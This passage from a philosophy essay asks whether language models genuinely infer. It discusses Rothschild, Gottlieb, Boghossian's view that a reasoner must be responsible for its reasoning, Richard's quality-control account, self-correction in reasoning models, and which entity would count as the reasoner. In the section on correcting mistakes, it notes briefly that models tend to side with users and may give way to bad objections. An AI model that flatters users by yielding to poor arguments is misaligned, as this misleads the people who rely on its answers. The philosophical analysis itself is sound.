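The philosopher Daniel Rothschild takes the opposite view in *Language and Thought*. In August 2024 he asked GPT-4o what would happen to a roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short. The model answered that the roll would move towards the lower side and might fall off, depending on the slope and the friction. Rothschild counts this as an inference about tables and basic physics. He argues that even a model that only repeated passages from its training data would have to solve a difficult inference problem to choose the right one.

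He contrasts such models with an imaginary program that he calls a "fluent idiot". When asked why American states have different birds as mascots, the program replies that birds build nests in many states. The reply is grammatical and vaguely on topic, as one might expect from a system that only linked words that often occur together. Language models give much better answers, so if they work by association, their associations must be far more complex than the program's.

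Rothschild also explains why training on text might produce an ability to infer. The sentence "your bicycle has been stolen" takes a few hundred bits to store, whereas fifteen seconds of poor-quality video of the theft takes about twelve million. The video shows the colour of the thief's coat and many other details that don't matter. Language leaves most of these out, so a system that predicts text can mainly learn what follows from the facts people care about. Predicting how a video continues is much harder, because it could continue in so many more ways.

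However, Rothschild's sense of "inference" doesn't require mental states. A complex enough system of associations might produce the same conclusions, so his argument doesn't refute Gottlieb and colleagues. Whether models infer also depends on which account of inference is correct. Buckner thinks inference is a refined form of association, so even if Gottlieb and colleagues are right that models only associate, he could still hold that some of those associations are inferences.

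### One process under two descriptions

In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) examine the argument that we don't need to mention reasoning because we can explain a model's output as next-token prediction or matrix multiplication. They point out that this argument works only if such explanations compete with explanations that mention reasoning. We can explain why someone reaches for a glass by describing her neurons or by saying that she is thirsty, and most people accept both. A critic of language models must either explain away human thinking in the same way or show why the two kinds of explanation are compatible for people but not for models.

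They add that next-token prediction covers many different tasks. Predicting the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" also means completing a logical argument. If the explanations do compete, the simpler one isn't automatically better. Any output is consistent with next-token prediction, so that description barely helps us predict what a model will do.

Gottlieb and colleagues avoid this objection because they don't infer from token prediction that models can't think. They treat association as a kind of thinking and argue separately that models only associate. Evidence that models associate can't establish this by itself. In one memory experiment, people study a list with words such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream", and many later remember seeing "sleep", which wasn't on it. The other words brought it to mind, but these people can also reason.

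Language models make mistakes that look similar. In an old riddle, a father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate on this boy, because he is my son." The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Grzankowski and colleagues report that models still gave this answer when the user had changed the story so that the mother died. People do something like this when they are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark and answer "two", although it was Noah's ark.

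Someone who has answered "two" will usually see her mistake when another person mentions Noah. A user could likewise remind a model that the boy's mother died in the crash. If the model then withdrew its answer, the correction would look more like a response to a reason, even if the mistake came from an association. The user would also have to try a bad objection, such as that surgeons never have children, because models tend to side with their users, as Floridi and colleagues note. A model that gave way to both objections would not be responding to how good they were.

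## Must a reasoner be responsible for its reasoning?

Even if a model withdrew its answer in response to good objections and kept it in response to bad ones, Boghossian would deny that it had inferred anything, because we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. At best, he writes, we might hold their designers, builders or users responsible.

### Machines, eyes and animals

Boghossian reached this view in 2018 by listing everything that people call inference, from explicit proofs to the workings of calculators, and asking which items belong together. His case against machines goes roughly like this:

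1. In the sense that matters to epistemology, a thinker who infers is responsible for having reasoned well or badly.
2. A thinker is responsible for her reasoning only if she controls it, so that she could have reasoned differently if she had thought it desirable.
3. Machines are not responsible for their reasoning.
4. So machines don't infer in the sense that matters to epistemology.

The same test excludes the visual system. Nobody thinks a person is irrational because one of the two equal lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion looks longer to her. Boghossian adds that once she knows about the illusion, she is responsible for not falling for it, but she still has no control over how the lines look.

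Animals fail at step 2, which requires control. Kornblith's plover stops its display for a harmless walker, but Boghossian finds it hard to see how an animal could have done otherwise in the relevant sense. He says little more about this and is reluctant to rely on claims about the minds of children and animals, which he thinks we don't understand well.

The fact that we don't hold machines responsible isn't enough to establish step 3, since our practice could be mistaken. The responsibility of designers doesn't establish it either. If a teacher shows her pupils a faulty method of long division, she is partly to blame for their wrong answers, but the pupils still did the dividing.

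Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that holding language models responsible would be wrong because responsibility requires an agent who can regard its actions as its own and answer for them. This is why we don't blame someone for harm she causes during an epileptic seizure. He grants that we can judge a model's output correct or incorrect, but he thinks the output, like a thermometer reading, has meaning only for the people who interpret it.

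If we suppose that models have belief-like states, we have set aside this last point. Keshet is also concerned with moral responsibility, and someone who misjudges a chess position has reasoned badly but done nothing morally wrong. His stronger point is that a model can't regard a conclusion as its own. But that means models can't infer only if inference requires responsibility.

### Is inferring more like promising or walking?

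Boghossian explicitly stipulates step 1. He holds that we can choose which notion of inference we are interested in, and he chooses one that includes responsibility, so his exclusion of machines rests partly on that choice. Someone who asks whether a language model infers may only want to know whether some of its beliefs are based on others.

The choice isn't arbitrary, though. Boghossian suggests that we judge a concept by what we would miss without it. With only Helmholtz's broad sense of "inference", we would miss the difference between steps we can hold a person responsible for and steps we can't. He doesn't mind if others use the word for both kinds of step, as long as they still distinguish the two.

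But if we had only Boghossian's concept, we would have no word for what the toddler does when she hears the front door and concludes that her father is home. Her conclusion can rest on good or bad grounds, even though nobody holds her responsible for it.

Boghossian's view requires inferring to be like promising. A toddler who repeats the words "I promise" hasn't promised anything, because promising means taking on a responsibility. But babies can walk even though they aren't responsible for where they walk, as adults are. If inferring is like walking, responsibility accompanies inference only in certain kinds of creatures.

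Some adult inferences suggest that a reasoner need not be responsible for its reasoning. During a psychotic episode, a man hears his neighbour's radio and concludes that the neighbour is spying on him. We don't hold him responsible for this conclusion, but he did infer it from what he heard. Boghossian could answer that the illness excuses the man, and that people need excuses only for things they do. That answer is reasonable, but it makes action, not responsibility, the mark of inference. A machine that lacked control would then fail to infer, whether or not anyone held it responsible.

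### Control without believing at will

If control means being able to reason differently whenever one thinks it desirable, people have little of it. Suppose someone offers the woman who remembers the rain a large sum of money to conclude that the streets are dry. She may think it desirable to do so, but she can't.

Sceptics about control argue that reasoning can't be a way of being active in what we believe, because it involves judgments that we neither decide on nor produce by carrying out an intention. *The activity of reasoning* sets out to answer this argument. Engel (2019), in *Sobre a natureza da inferência em Boghossian*, contrasts believing for reasons with acting for reasons, and argues that inference seems active only because it is conceptually connected with belief.

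*Reasoning and its limits* replies that such objections rely on assumptions that could also exclude clear cases of action. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill, for example, can't choose the total she reaches, but adding up the bill is still something she does. She can choose whether to start, how carefully to work and whether to check the result.

A better account of control would explain how reasons can change what a person believes. In *Believing One's Reasons Are Good*, Leite starts from the fact that people can change their beliefs in response to reasons when they deliberate. He thinks this is enough to make them accountable for their beliefs, even if they can't believe at will. The woman can't conclude that the streets are dry just because someone pays her to, but she can if she learns about the roof and decides that the rain is no longer evidence that they're wet.

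On this account, a machine isn't excluded just because its computations determine its output. Boghossian sets aside the general problem of how any action can be free. Keshet points out that randomness isn't authorship, so random sampling wouldn't give a model control. A model would have something like Leite's kind of control if it could evaluate its reasons and if its conclusions depended on that evaluation. The second requirement is close to the taking condition, but it concerns what the model can do when it deliberates, not what happens in every inference.

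### Answering for a belief that one keeps

The philosopher Mark Richard, whom Boghossian quotes, agrees that people are responsible for their reasoning but denies that this requires them to perform it. In his example, a light won't go on, and he concludes that he probably pulled a wire out of the fixture when he changed the bulb. Some quick, unobserved process produces this belief. But once he has it, he can check whether it follows and keep it, reject it or suspend judgment. He compares himself to an executive in charge of quality control, who is responsible for what the factory produces although she doesn't assemble anything.

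Boghossian replies that this makes Richard responsible for the belief but not for the reasoning that led to it, since he would be just as responsible for keeping a belief that had come to him by association. Boghossian also points out that to find out whether he should keep the belief, Richard has to reason about whether it follows from what he already believed, and whether it is so implausible that he should give up a premise instead. This reasoning is fully explicit, so not all reasoning can be a process that merely delivers results.

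This second reply shows that a responsible thinker must be able to reason explicitly. It doesn't show that she performs every inference, because Richard requires only that she be able to check a belief. He could add that checking also consists of quick steps that she doesn't observe, each of which she could check in turn. Boghossian would object that the checking is then no more her own work than the original inference was.

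Richard also answers the charge that his argument covers only the resulting belief. He argues that we hold adults responsible for implicit bias, which means holding them responsible for the mechanism that produces their biased beliefs. If the mechanism is faulty, they should try to change it or watch for its effects. Boghossian replies that this applies only to people who know they have the fault. A man who doesn't know he is colour-blind makes faulty judgments about colours, but he isn't irrational.

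Richard's account allows us to criticise a reasoning process, at least when the thinker could have checked it. It can therefore accommodate the gambler who expects tails after five heads, whose case may seem to support Boghossian because we criticise his reasoning even though he doesn't know that it is faulty. The gambler could have found his mistake by thinking about what he already knew about coins, whereas the colour-blind man could not have found his by thinking.

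### When a model corrects itself

A reasoning model seems to fit Richard's description well. It produces a sentence one token at a time, through a series of forward passes that it doesn't observe. The sentence then becomes part of its input, and the model can write that the step was wrong and start again. If this counts as checking, the model meets Richard's condition even though it controls nothing within a single pass. For Boghossian, the same question then arises about the checking, which would have to be reasoning that the model itself performs.

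The fact that the correction is further output doesn't disqualify the model, because a person's spoken correction is also further behaviour. What matters is why the model wrote it. Someone who objects that the correction is only output could cite a similar point about chains of thought, which Markus Pantsar made at a workshop. Kasprowicz reports in *Who Is About to Reason in Science?* that Pantsar described them as another output of the model and not a view of the process behind its answer.

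As we saw, models write words of doubt even when a probe finds them confident throughout, so the word "wait" doesn't show that a model is checking its work. The model in the Huhulian example carried on from the altered figure without objecting to it. To test whether a model checks its work, researchers could insert mistakes into some of its chains and leave others intact. A model that checks should make corrections mainly in the chains with mistakes. It should also withdraw the later claims that depended on a mistake and keep those that didn't.

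Keshet holds that when a reasoning model chooses among several answers, it doesn't recognise any of them as supported by better reasons. This is plausible when a program collects several answers and returns the most common one, but less plausible when the model rejects a step because of a specific fault. Keshet also describes training only as the prediction of existing text, which leaves out reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards success, so it could strengthen a habit of rechecking earlier steps because the habit catches mistakes, and not just because people write that way.

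People may begin checking their reasoning because a step feels unreliable. Shea suggests that feelings of reliability and unreliability help reflective thinkers meet the demands of epistemic responsibility. An internal signal could play a similar role in a model if it became stronger after weak steps and led the model to review them.

Even a model that corrected itself well might not be answerable for its reasoning. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes a practice in which people ask each other for reasons and keep track of what each is committed to and entitled to claim. According to *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), people assess a model's output within this practice, but the model doesn't take part in the assessing. A model can appear to take part by writing that a user has contradicted himself, but it isn't held to its own commitments in the usual way. If it gives up a claim when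 a user corrects it, it may repeat the claim in a new conversation, with nothing to remind it of the correction.

A man with severe amnesia also can't stand by his concessions the next day. But he is reasoning if he withdraws a conclusion because a friend shows him that it doesn't follow, even if he soon forgets the exchange. So inference doesn't seem to require lasting answerability. A model's corrections could be evidence that it infers even if it made no sense to blame the model.

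### Which thing would be the reasoner?

It is also unclear what we would hold responsible. Gottlieb and colleagues mention the trained model and its running instances as candidates. Two others are the character the model presents and the larger system of the model and its tools.

The trained model may run in thousands of conversations at once, and may conclude in one that the streets are wet and in another that they are dry. If the model itself were the thinker, it would hold both conclusions at the same time. It seems better to say that the weights provide abilities, and perhaps standing beliefs, that different instances use.

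A running instance fits the rain example better. The premises, the conclusion and any later withdrawal all occur in one conversation, so the instance can lose a reason and give up the conclusion that rested on it. It is a strange thing to hold responsible, however. A person who reasons badly can usually learn from the mistake. When an instance reasons badly, developers can retrain the model to make similar mistakes less likely, but that instance won't learn from this.

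The character is what users seem to talk to, such as a helpful assistant or a detective in a story. If a user asks the model to play a gambler who expects tails after five heads, the character makes a bad inference, but the instance may have computed the odds correctly and written what such a gambler would say. A novelist can likewise choose the murderer first and then invent the clues from which her detective infers who it was. When a model writes as its usual assistant, the instance may reason as the character does, but we can't tell this from the character's words alone.

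Models can also use tools, such as a calculator or a theorem prover. A model and a prover together may get from axioms to a theorem, but it doesn't follow that the model has inferred the theorem from the axioms. The same problem arises inside the network, where one part may produce the result. Gottlieb and colleagues therefore don't accept that models infer just because they can play chess or write code.

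Only some properties of a part also belong to the whole. A person with a broken arm is injured, but a person doesn't pump blood just because her heart does. A part's inference belongs to the whole only if the premises and the conclusion are beliefs of the whole, because basing is a relation between the beliefs of one thinker. The man at the window believes that the street is wet, but he has no beliefs about the pattern of light on his retina. He can't doubt that the pattern is there, or give up a conclusion because he was wrong about it. His visual system may infer something from the pattern, but he has not based any belief on it.

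A language model might similarly have a component that works out which noun is the subject of a sentence. If nothing else in the model can use or correct the information the component starts from, the inference belongs at most to the component. The internal state representing Texas is more plausibly one of the model's own premises if the model can also use it to answer other questions and revises it when a user gives it new information.

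The theorem prover can be right about the axioms even if the model does not understand how they lead to the theorem. The model is then like Hardy, who could accept Ramanujan's result only by trusting him. If the model infers anything, it infers that the theorem is true from the fact that a reliable program has proved it.
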